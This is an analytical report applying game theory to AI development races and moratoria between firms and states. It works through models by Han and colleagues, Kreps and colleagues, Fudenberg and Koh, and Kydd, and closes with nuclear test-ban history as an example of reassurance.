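When x is 0.5, a year of racing turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. If q is also 0.2, a prize worth less than three years of mutual restraint is enough to break the truce. When a year of cheating hardly changes the odds, the truce can survive a very large prize. But someone who values superintelligence at 10,000 on this scale would cheat for an improvement of less than 0.05% in the odds.

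How much a year of racing changes the odds depends partly on how close the developers are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between racing and pausing. In the model, the temptation to race is strongest when the states are almost level, since a short sprint could then decide the winner. The model also suggests that a mutual pause would be easier to sustain if the winner gained a smaller advantage. On this account, frontier developers that release comparable AI models within months of each other are in the more dangerous position.

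### A race with income along the way

Real developers also earn money before anyone wins. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model with both kinds of reward, so that they could compare a near finish line with a distant one. Two developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI, which takes W rounds of development. (W is no longer the prize, which Han and colleagues call B.) In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely, under these rules:

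- A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds to finish.
- The market is worth b in each round, and the developers share it in proportion to their speeds.
- The first to finish wins B. If they finish together, they share it.
- In each round, there is a probability f that somebody finds out about a developer's unsafe work. It then earns nothing in that round.
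- A developer that always works unsafely has a probability d of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. One that cuts corners in half of the rounds runs half that risk.

The payoffs in a single round, before any prize or disaster, are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − f)b/(s + 1) + fb − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − f)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − f²)b/2 |

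The formula at the top right is the longest because a safe developer gets the whole market if somebody exposes its unsafe rival, and only the smaller share otherwise. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and f = 0.1, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 1.98 each. When only one developer is safe, it earns 0.84 and its unsafe rival earns 2.16. On these payoffs alone the game is a deadlock, so only the risk of disaster can make safety worthwhile.

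Han and colleagues compare three strategies for a developer: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means playing tit for tat. The next table shows a developer's average payoff per round, calculated from their formulas with a prize of 10,000 and a disaster risk of 60%.

| Developer and rival | Near finish (W = 100) | Distant finish (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 1.0 |
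| Always safe, against always unsafe | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Conditionally safe, against always unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Always unsafe, against conditionally safe | 60.8 | 0.80 |
| Both always unsafe | 30.8 | 0.80 |

When the finish is near, the prize makes up almost all of a developer's payoff. Two safe developers get 5,000 each over 100 rounds, or 50 a round, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the full 10,000 in 67 rounds, or about 150 a round. Even with a 60% chance of losing it all, the unsafe developer can expect about 60 a round, which is more than the safe developers get.

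Conditional safety does not help here. By the end of the first round, the unsafe developer is half a step ahead. Its rival then matches its speed but never catches up, and so loses the entire prize. The retaliation lowers the unsafe developer's payoff only from 60.9 to 60.8. When the finish is a million rounds away, the prize adds almost nothing per round and both developers depend on the market. An unsafe developer then does worse than it would if both were safe.

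Han and colleagues do not assume that developers calculate their best strategy. They use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. In a population of 100 virtual developers, each compares its average payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is how much more the other earns. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns the same with a probability of 50%. Occasionally a developer tries a different strategy at random. Han and colleagues then work out how much of the time, in the long run, the population spends with each strategy.

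A simpler test, called risk dominance, gives the direction of this process. Of two strategies, imitation favours the one that earns more against a population split evenly between them. When the finish is near, only the prize matters. A safe developer gets half of it against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one, s times as fast, but keeps it only with probability 1 − d. Safety therefore spreads when

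½ > (1 − d)(s + s/2), or d > 1 − 1/(3s).

Both developers are better off if both are safe when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, this threshold is 33%, compared with 78% for the previous one. At risks between 33% and 78%, all developers would gain from safety, but imitation leads them to abandon it. In an earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han and colleagues found that unsafe developers made up 81% of the population in the long run at a risk of 75%, and none of it at 90%. They consider unsafe development better for everyone when the risk is below 33%, but they measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff. Adding the conditional strategy changed neither threshold.

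Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity can sustain safety by itself when the finish is distant, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. The numbers support this conclusion less than they support the one about a near finish. At a 60% risk, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.84 and would earn only 0.80 by becoming unsafe too, so it would stay safe without any reciprocity.

At lower risks, the result depends on a questionable formula. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one works unsafely in every round after the first, so under the model's rules it runs almost the full risk of disaster. The formula for its payoff leaves this risk out. Including it lowers the payoff from 2.0 to 0.8. At f = 0.1, it also means that conditional safety spreads only once the disaster risk reaches just under 50%, rather than 25%. Unconditional safety spreads at 56%, so reciprocity makes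 a difference only in the narrow range between these two thresholds. The correction hardly affects the result for a near finish, where the conditionally safe developer has already lost the prize.

The model also excludes some tempting strategies. Against a rival that is always safe, a developer that cut corners in 40% of rounds would average 1.11 when the finish is distant, more than it could get by always or never cutting corners. None of the three strategies lets a developer do this, or behave safely until the last round and then cheat. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to a similar restriction. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the incentives created by a known end, partial cooperation could last a long time, but players eventually exploited cooperation until it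 died out.

In this model, whether the finish is near or distant depends on how the prize per round, B/W, compares with the value of the market, b. With a prize of 10,000 and a market worth 4, the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. If a round is a generation of AI models and only ten remain, the finish is distant only if winning is worth much less than ten generations of sales. Few people who expect superintelligence would value winning so low. Developers' beliefs about the finish may also matter more than where it is. Han and colleagues warn that announcing that AGI is imminent could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions. The journal version of their paper, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that believing there is a race can create one, even if the belief was false at first.

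### How a reputation can hold off the end

Backward induction predicts that nobody will cooperate in a game of known length, but people in experiments often do, at least for a while. Kreps and colleagues showed that this can be rational if one player is slightly unsure about the other. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is a committed tit-for-tat player and a 90% chance that B is selfish. If B races without provocation, A will know that B is selfish, and both will race from then on. A selfish B therefore has a reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player.

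With the usual payoffs and no discounting, the incentives with n periods left are as follows:

- A can hold back until B first races, and then race for good. If B is committed to tit for tat, this earns A 2 more per period than constant racing. If B is selfish, A loses at most 1 compared with constant racing. A can therefore expect to gain at least 0.2n − 1, which is 19 if 100 periods remain.
- While B plays tit for tat, their totals can never differ by more than 5, so B shares in A's gain.
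- If B races first, it gains at most 4 over constant racing, and gains nothing more after that.

B prefers to keep pretending when enough periods remain, and the proof by Kreps and colleagues guarantees that it will while more than 62 remain. Neither player races while more than 63 remain, if we exclude equilibria that could be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The 63-period threshold depends on the payoffs and on A's doubt about B, but not on the length of the game. It falls to 15 if A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is committed to tit for tat, and rises to 603 if A thinks there is a 1% chance. If A thinks there is a 10% chance, the players cooperate for at least 937 periods of a 1,000-period game.

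An AI race with ten or twenty generations to go would fall entirely within the last 63 periods, where the proof does not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation might still last longer than the proof requires. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which their bound is 10 periods but the players should defect only in the last one. In that example, however, A is certain that B plays tit for tat. Andreoni and Miller found in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the theory predicted behaviour in the laboratory fairly well.

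The theory takes A's doubt as given. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman uses an evolutionary model to explain how such doubt could arise. The doubt can also be indirect. Even if A knows that B is selfish, B may keep up the pretence because it is not sure that A knows. A then plays along because it benefits too.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a doubt that fits AI companies better. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative partner, as in a stag hunt. The players can then cooperate until the last few periods, treating any breach as proof that the offender is selfish. Both must have this doubt, and even then the game has other equilibria in which long-run cooperation never develops. A rival that half-believes a chief executive's statement in favour of a pause has this doubt,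 so such statements may make a truce possible without making it likely.

A decisive prize weakens both versions of the reputation argument. Suppose winning is worth 43, and racing alone for one period raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.1 and lowers the rival's by the same amount. This adds 4.3 to T and subtracts 4.3 from S. At a 10% doubt, the final stretch in which the proof guarantees nothing grows from 63 periods to 192.

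A bigger problem is that the last period of a race to superintelligence could decide almost everything. Kreps and colleagues treat the last period as no more important than any other, so a player who trusts a rival for one period too long loses very little. If a truce held for nine generations and failed in the tenth, the early systems would be safer, but the most dangerous one would still be built in a race. The developers also would not know which generation would be the last. A developer that suspected its rival of preparing a final sprint would want to start first, so the truce could break down well before the finish.

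A reputation also protects a developer only if its rivals can act on what they learn. If one secret training run could win the race, the other developers would discover that the winner was selfish too late to respond, and their earlier restraint would not have protected them. If the leader instead needed three or four generations to become unbeatable, and its rivals could see it pulling ahead, they would have two or three chances to respond, so the threat of retaliation could still deter it.

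## The view that shared danger makes restraint pay for itself

A developer gains nothing by winning the race if its AI then ruins everyone, including the developer. On this view, even selfish developers therefore have a reason to hold back, at least if their rivals do the same.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most detailed version of this argument for companies. It models when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government making them.

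### Two firms and a safety line

Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and immediately sees what the other has done. The rest of the model works as follows:

- Safety: a safety line, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- Danger: nothing can go wrong while the frontier is on or below the line. Once the leader crosses it, both firms face a hazard rate that rises, or at least never falls, as the frontier moves further above the line. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
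- Profit: a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. At any moment the firm earns e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), and it discounts future profit at rate r.

No firm can win this race, and the firms keep earning until a disaster stops them. There is therefore no decisive prize to undermine restraint, as there would be in a race with a finish line.

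Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at top speed. The pacing profile depends on where the firms stand:

- If they are tied on the safety line, both develop at speed g and so stay on it.
- If they are tied below the line, they race up to it. If they are tied a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are tied far above it, they race for ever, because waiting would cost too much.
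- If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level. The leader does whatever is most profitable given that the follower is racing, which may mean waiting for it.

Both profiles depend only on the current state.

### Why both racing and pacing can last

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. If one unit of time is ten years, racing raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it by 10% a year, and the firms discount the future by 30% a year. The hazard is zero on the line and increases steadily above it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the line worth the same. In this example, the effective hazard is 0.9, or 9% a year.

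If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β, which is 1. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), or 0.5. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 to the growth rate, and is worth it only if the effective hazard is lower than that. In units of current profit,

joint pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, and

joint racing is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.3448.

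A leader that slows down alone gives up more than it would if both firms slowed down, because its rival's progress, which hurts it, does not slow. Slowing down alone lowers its growth rate by (1 − g)α = 1.0. The amounts given up in these two cases are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem.

| Effective hazard | If a unit of time is ten years | Which profiles are Markov perfect equilibria |
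|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α = 1.0 | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

At 0.9, the firms in the example are in the middle region. Pacing lasts because if one firm pulled ahead, its rival would immediately start racing too. The first firm would gain almost no lead, and endless racing would be worth 0.3448 to it, compared with 0.4 for pacing.

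Racing lasts because neither firm can bring about joint pacing on its own. Suppose one firm is on the safety line with a lead of 0.1, or one year of development at top speed. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival catches up after two years. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, having given up its lead for two safe years. That outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing throughout.

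In this example, ten years of racing would bring an 80% chance of disaster under the rising hazard that Fudenberg and Koh use. The firms could still be stuck racing, because they count only their own profits and discount future profits heavily.

The three regions correspond to the three games from the start of the report. Suppose two firms tied on the line each choose permanently between pacing and racing, and the hazard above the line is constant. Their payoffs, in years of current profit, are as follows.

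| Hazard per year | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.56 | 4.00 | 4.35 | 3.03 | deadlock |
| 9% | 4.17 | 4.00 | 3.45 | 2.56 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.38 | stag hunt |

When the hazard is constant, the game changes exactly at the two cutoffs. At a hazard of 9%, shared danger is not enough to make restraint worthwhile. A firm could get 4.17 by racing if its rival kept pacing, and only the rival's quick response deters it. The hazard has to be above the upper cutoff for the danger alone to make a firm want to pace when its rival does.

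Both firms racing is still an equilibrium of the one-off stag hunt. In the full model it is not, because firms can change speed at any time. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety line would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed, so it would not carry out a plan to race in every situation. Firms may still race at times, since the pacing profile has them race when the frontier is already far above the line.

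A firm can also protect itself by stopping. Its rival then takes the lead, controls the danger alone and has its own profits to protect. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to cap the probability of disaster by any date in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the line. The result holds only if r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of top speed.

### Racing as a threat

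Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to past behaviour. For two firms tied on the safety line, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. This holds for a wide range of profit functions.

In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, the developers also needed a discount factor of at least 0.5, because a cheater could exploit its rival for a whole period. Here the rival responds immediately, so the cheater never gets the temptation payoff. If developers learned of cheating only after a delay, pacing would be harder to sustain.

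The threat to race also has to be credible. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α. Above that level, a firm that was supposed to punish its rival by racing might prefer to hold back. Greater danger therefore strengthens deterrence only while firms would still be willing to race.

The most profitable equilibrium need not be the safest. If a firm's own capability raises its profit fast enough, the two firms can earn more by taking turns racing above the safety line than by pacing. This requires α to exceed the discount rate plus the hazard, which is not the case in the numerical example. When the condition does hold, profit-seeking firms that cooperate well might agree on a dangerous pattern of development.

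### When a leader waits for its follower

A leader that waits loses its head start, so it should wait only if the head start is small enough and the follower is likely to pace after catching up. The table applies the model's formulas to a leader on the safety line with an effective hazard of 9% a year. For this leader, racing forever is worth 3.45 years of current profit, whatever the size of its head start.

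| Head start at top speed | Time until the follower draws level | Waiting, if the follower then paces | Waiting, if the follower keeps racing | Chance of pacing that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 3.70 | 3.40 | 17% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 3.53 | 3.37 | 48% |
| 3 years | 6 years | 3.44 | 3.35 | none is high enough |

A leader with a one-year head start risks little by waiting, so it needs only slight confidence that the follower will pace. Once the head start reaches about 2.9 years, waiting is no better than endless racing, even if the follower is certain to pace. Above the upper cutoff, the leader paces from the safety line whatever its head start.

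If the leader is already above the line, it must also consider how long safety will take to catch up. It may pause immediately, race forever, or race a little further and then pause. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the best plan is to race briefly and then stop, and the follower catches up with the leader before safety does. An equilibrium that ends in safe pacing can therefore begin with a dangerous period.

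Under the pacing profile, the follower races throughout the wait, so in this model a follower that keeps racing while the leader slows down is not breaking a truce. Its intentions become clear only when it catches up.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster progress on safety favours pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 5% and 10% a year to 2% and 4%. For firms facing a hazard of 3% a year, only racing can last at the lower g, but either racing or pacing can last at the higher one. If the hazard increases steadily with distance from the line, faster progress on safety helps less, because it also keeps racing firms closer to the line. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at top speed.

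A higher hazard also makes pacing more attractive. Patience does so only if the hazard rises as the firms move further from the line, because patient firms give more weight to later danger. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs do not depend on r.

The formulas also imply that fiercer competition can make pacing easier to sustain. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, so that each firm's progress harms its rival almost as much as it helps the firm itself, the lower cutoff falls from 5% to 1% a year. The firms then gain very little by racing in step, so pacing can last at a much lower level of danger. The upper cutoff stays at 10%, however, so fiercer competition does not make it easier to leave a race that has already begun.

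### Why low or unequal estimates of risk lead to racing

Below the lower cutoff, no threat or promise can sustain permanent pacing. At a hazard of 3% a year, joint pacing is worth 4.00 years of current profit, but a firm that starts level on the safety line can get at least 4.35 by racing, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms also discount the future heavily enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium from that starting point leads to endless racing. In this example, their proof requires a discount rate above 47% a year. At 30%, the firms might still find some pattern slower than an all-out race.

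The firms in the model know the hazard, but real developers have to act on estimates. If the true hazard is a constant 9% a year and both firms believe it is 3%, they will race. They will expect a 26% chance of disaster over ten years, when the actual chance is 59%.

Disagreement about the hazard has much the same effect. Suppose firm A estimates it at 3% and firm B at 9%. A races whatever B does. B knows this, and at 9% its best reply is to race too. If B estimated the hazard at 12%, it would slow down, but only until A overtook it. From then on A would set the frontier, and B could no longer reduce the danger by going slowly. The less worried firm therefore determines how dangerous the race becomes, and persuading only one firm that the danger is serious may achieve little.

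Public statements do not show how far developers disagree about the risk of catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and xAI founder Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. The essay concludes from these estimates that cooperation should be possible. But 10% is exactly the essay's threshold if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and Altman's "not zero" could mean 1%.

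The essay also quotes a strong objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realize that a few months' lead might become permanent. Their fear of the technology and their desire for it would then grow together. The essay's threshold, W / (W + D), doesn't change if W, the value of winning, and D, the size of the disaster, both double.

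### The case for a moratorium between states

Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer this kind of argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for the state that is winning it:

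- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the project before it is finished.
- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control.
- Even a system under control would give a few people enough power to override the institutions of a democracy.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also stress loss of control in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, because the older literature on arms races has no equivalent. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by sprinting to win.

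Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) A state should then hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore argue that verification need not be close to perfect.

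Another example is much less favourable to restraint. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build.

The two figures differ because the first example assumes that a state that holds back alone ends up only slightly worse off than in a mutual race, while the second assumes that it suffers something as bad as extinction. The second example fits Katzke and Futerman's own assumption about survival better, so their argument supports mutual restraint more strongly than it supports weak verification. Greater danger would still reduce the confidence needed. If the risk of losing control were 40%, the United States would need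 to be only 60% sure that China would hold back.

Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium becomes a state's best choice. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled superintelligence harms everybody by C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, compared with none for a winner that paused.

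The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. It shows what the states do at different values of C.

| Chances of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
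| 90% and 10% | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | never | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. Evenly matched states need to trust each other unless the catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as victory is good. At the higher level of uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the figures for these states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the contest.

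These thresholds are low partly because, in this model, when both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence and nobody gained anything, C would have to reach 5.7 before mutual restraint was stable, instead of 1.6 for evenly matched states. The formula W / (W + D) also gives 5.7 for a risk of 15%.

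The assumption also explains why this model's result for leaders differs from Fudenberg and Koh's. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far ahead is more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a large lead makes a firm less willing to wait because waiting lasts until the whole lead is gone. A leader's willingness to hold back therefore depends on whether it can stay ahead while doing so.

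Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government's estimate of C has passed a threshold, and belief in the prize may have grown too. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is consistent with a W close to 1. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the same researchers concede that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

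### More rivals, slower safety and smaller disasters

Both formal models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a moratorium harder to sustain. With five developers, a single one that thinks the danger is small can keep the race going. Each developer also needs more confidence in each rival. If it needs 90% confidence that all four rivals will hold back, and their decisions are independent, it has to be about 97% sure of each one.

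The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no influence on safety, which advances at speed g even during a pause. Real AI developers do much of the safety research themselves. If they can learn how to control more capable systems only by building them, a pause could slow safety down and the wait could last much longer. If they moved staff from capabilities to safety during the pause, g would rise and the cutoffs would fall, but each developer would prefer to let the others fund research that protected them all. The model's firms can also see exactly where the safety line is. Real developers might agree to stay behind it and still disagree about whether they had crossed it.

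The most important assumption is that a disaster ends every developer's profits. This is plausible for a catastrophe that kills or disempowers humanity, and perhaps for an accident so bad that governments shut down the whole industry. Many smaller failures would hurt mainly the developer responsible, and its rivals might gain customers. Others would hurt the public but leave developers' profits largely intact, so a purely selfish firm would have little reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms took losses to society into account. Their result depends on developers recognizing a shared danger before the disaster happens, and a run of smaller accidents might not convince them that the danger is shared.

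## The view that restraint shows good intentions and changes what rivals do next

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with a two-year head start should wait for its follower only if it sees at least a 48% chance that the follower will pace after catching up. On this view, developers can get that kind of confidence from each other's restraint. A developer that gives up something valuable shows that it would rather cooperate than exploit its rivals, which makes them more willing to hold back too. Political scientists call this reassurance. They developed most of the theory for hostile states, so much of the evidence comes from the Cold War.

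### What a pause tells a rival

Suppose developers A and B are in a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is 4q from holding back and 2 + q from racing, so A should hold back when q is at least 2/3.

A does not know B's type. B may be a cooperator, which will hold back in the next period, or an exploiter, which will race. A thinks the chances are equal, so it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, and it races. Then B pauses. If cooperators pause 90% of the time and exploiters 30%, as in the earlier example of a reciprocator and an exploiter, the probability that B is a cooperator becomes

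(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Holding back is now worth 3 to A and racing is worth 2.75, so A holds back too. But if exploiters also pause 90% of the time, the probability that B is a cooperator stays at 0.5 and A keeps racing, even though B made the same sacrifice. When cooperators pause 90% of the time, a pause changes A's behaviour only if exploiters pause no more than 45% of the time.

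Not pausing is also informative. In the first case, A's estimate would have fallen from 50% to 12.5% if B had not paused.

A more suspicious rival needs to see more restraint. If A starts with a 10% estimate that the other developer has good intentions, three pauses in a row raise that estimate to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. This assumes that an exploiter decides afresh each time whether to pause. If an exploiter has settled on a long deception, it will pause every time, so the second and third pauses give A no further evidence.

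Even a well-founded belief in B's good intentions may not be enough for A to hold back, because B must also trust A. If A is 75% sure that B is a cooperator but sees only an 80% chance that a cooperative B trusts A, the probability that B will hold back is 60%. That is below the 2/3 A requires to hold back, so A races. Both developers may therefore have to offer reassurance.

### How large the first concession should be

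Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way to start this process between the superpowers. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes how it works:

- One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, and states clearly that it is following a new policy.
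- It invites the other side to take a step of its own, but does not say which. A tense rival would probably think any specific demand excessive.
- If the rival responds, the next step is somewhat larger.
- If the rival does nothing, the first side keeps taking small steps, so that the rival cannot dismiss the change as a trick.
- If the rival does something hostile, the first side responds firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but not so harshly that it ends the process.

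The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also by Bunn, describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger security, yet large enough to convince an adversary that something has changed. Critics of reassurance doubt that any step can be both safe and convincing. They argue that an exploiter will copy a safe step, and that a step that gives up too much for an exploiter to copy will also be too risky for a well-meaning state that distrusts its rival.

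Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that rational players can solve this problem if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model with two rounds, in each of which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. For a trustworthy player, R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, as in a stag hunt. For an exploiter, R = 1 and T = 2, with P and S unchanged, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The model multiplies the first-round payoffs by α, which measures the stakes of the first round relative to the second.

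Each player initially believes that the other is trustworthy with probability t. Suppose trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and exploiters do not, so that everyone's type is known in the second round. Two conditions must hold for players to behave this way.

- Exploiters must not want to pretend. An exploiter that defects at once expects 2αt. One that cooperates first and defects later expects α(2t − 1) + 2t. Pretending does not pay if α is at least 2t.
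- Trustworthy players must be willing to take the risk. Cooperating is worth α(3t − 1) + 2t to them and defecting is worth αt. They cooperate if α(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t.

| Initial trust, t | Smallest α that exploiters will not copy | Largest α that trustworthy players will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | no limit |

Kydd's answer to the critics is that some concession always works, however low the initial trust. But when trust is low, the range of concessions that work is very narrow. At 10% trust, the first round must matter between 20% and 25% as much as the second. Governments and companies cannot measure each other's stakes that precisely.

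The model also shows why it is difficult for a developer to reassure its rivals when the future matters far more than the present. If the next generation of AI models is worth fifty times as much as the current one, α is 0.02. An exploiter will then hold back in the current generation to be trusted in the next, unless its rival's initial trust is 1% or lower. Early restraint is the strongest evidence of good intentions when the developer could have gained something important by racing.

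Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played 24 to 43 games per session for small sums of money. The computer made each player trustworthy or untrustworthy and told them the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. It also varied the first-round stakes, α, from 0.2 to 2. The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. When α was 0.2, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation revealed little. When α was 2, they made nearly 85%, but few trustworthy players were willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were between these extremes.

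However, they cooperated much less than rational players would have. The model predicts that trustworthy pairs will always reach cooperation in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. But when initial trust was one third, 60% to 80% of these pairs failed to reach it even at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust reduced cooperation more than Kydd's theory predicts. Unlike AI developers, these players knew the exact payoffs and odds and saw every move immediately.

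### Two halts to nuclear testing

On 31 October 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no inspectors. Time reported in 1959 that the Soviet Union had promised not to resume until another country did, which meant that the United States would suffer a propaganda loss if it resumed first. The halt lasted 34 months. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of about 50 tests, and the United States tested a weapon underground later that month.

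A White House statement in the archive of the American Presidency Project complained that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". During the halt, a state that was preparing to test looked the same from abroad as one that was not, so another month without an explosion was little evidence of what the Soviet Union would do later. Time reported in 1962 that Kennedy would now insist on inspections for test preparations as well as for tests. His government also revised its view of the earlier test-ban talks, concluding in another statement in the same archive that the Soviet Union had obstructed them to leave itself free to test.

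Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, blamed Western threats of war over Germany for the Soviet return to nuclear testing, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. If that was his real reason, Soviet leaders may have been sincere about the moratorium in 1958 and changed their minds later. Pressure to resume testing was also growing in the United States, and the National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure on both sides.

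Osgood still supported unilateral steps in October 1961, while the Soviet tests were going on. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk he gave that month. He argued that the superpowers were geared to respond to each other's moves, so the pattern that had driven the build-up could also drive a reduction.

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. Bunn writes that it also paused its tests unannounced. Within ten days, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in July they completed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Over the following months,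 each cut its military spending, its production of nuclear material for weapons and its front-line forces in Central Europe, without detailed negotiations or verification.

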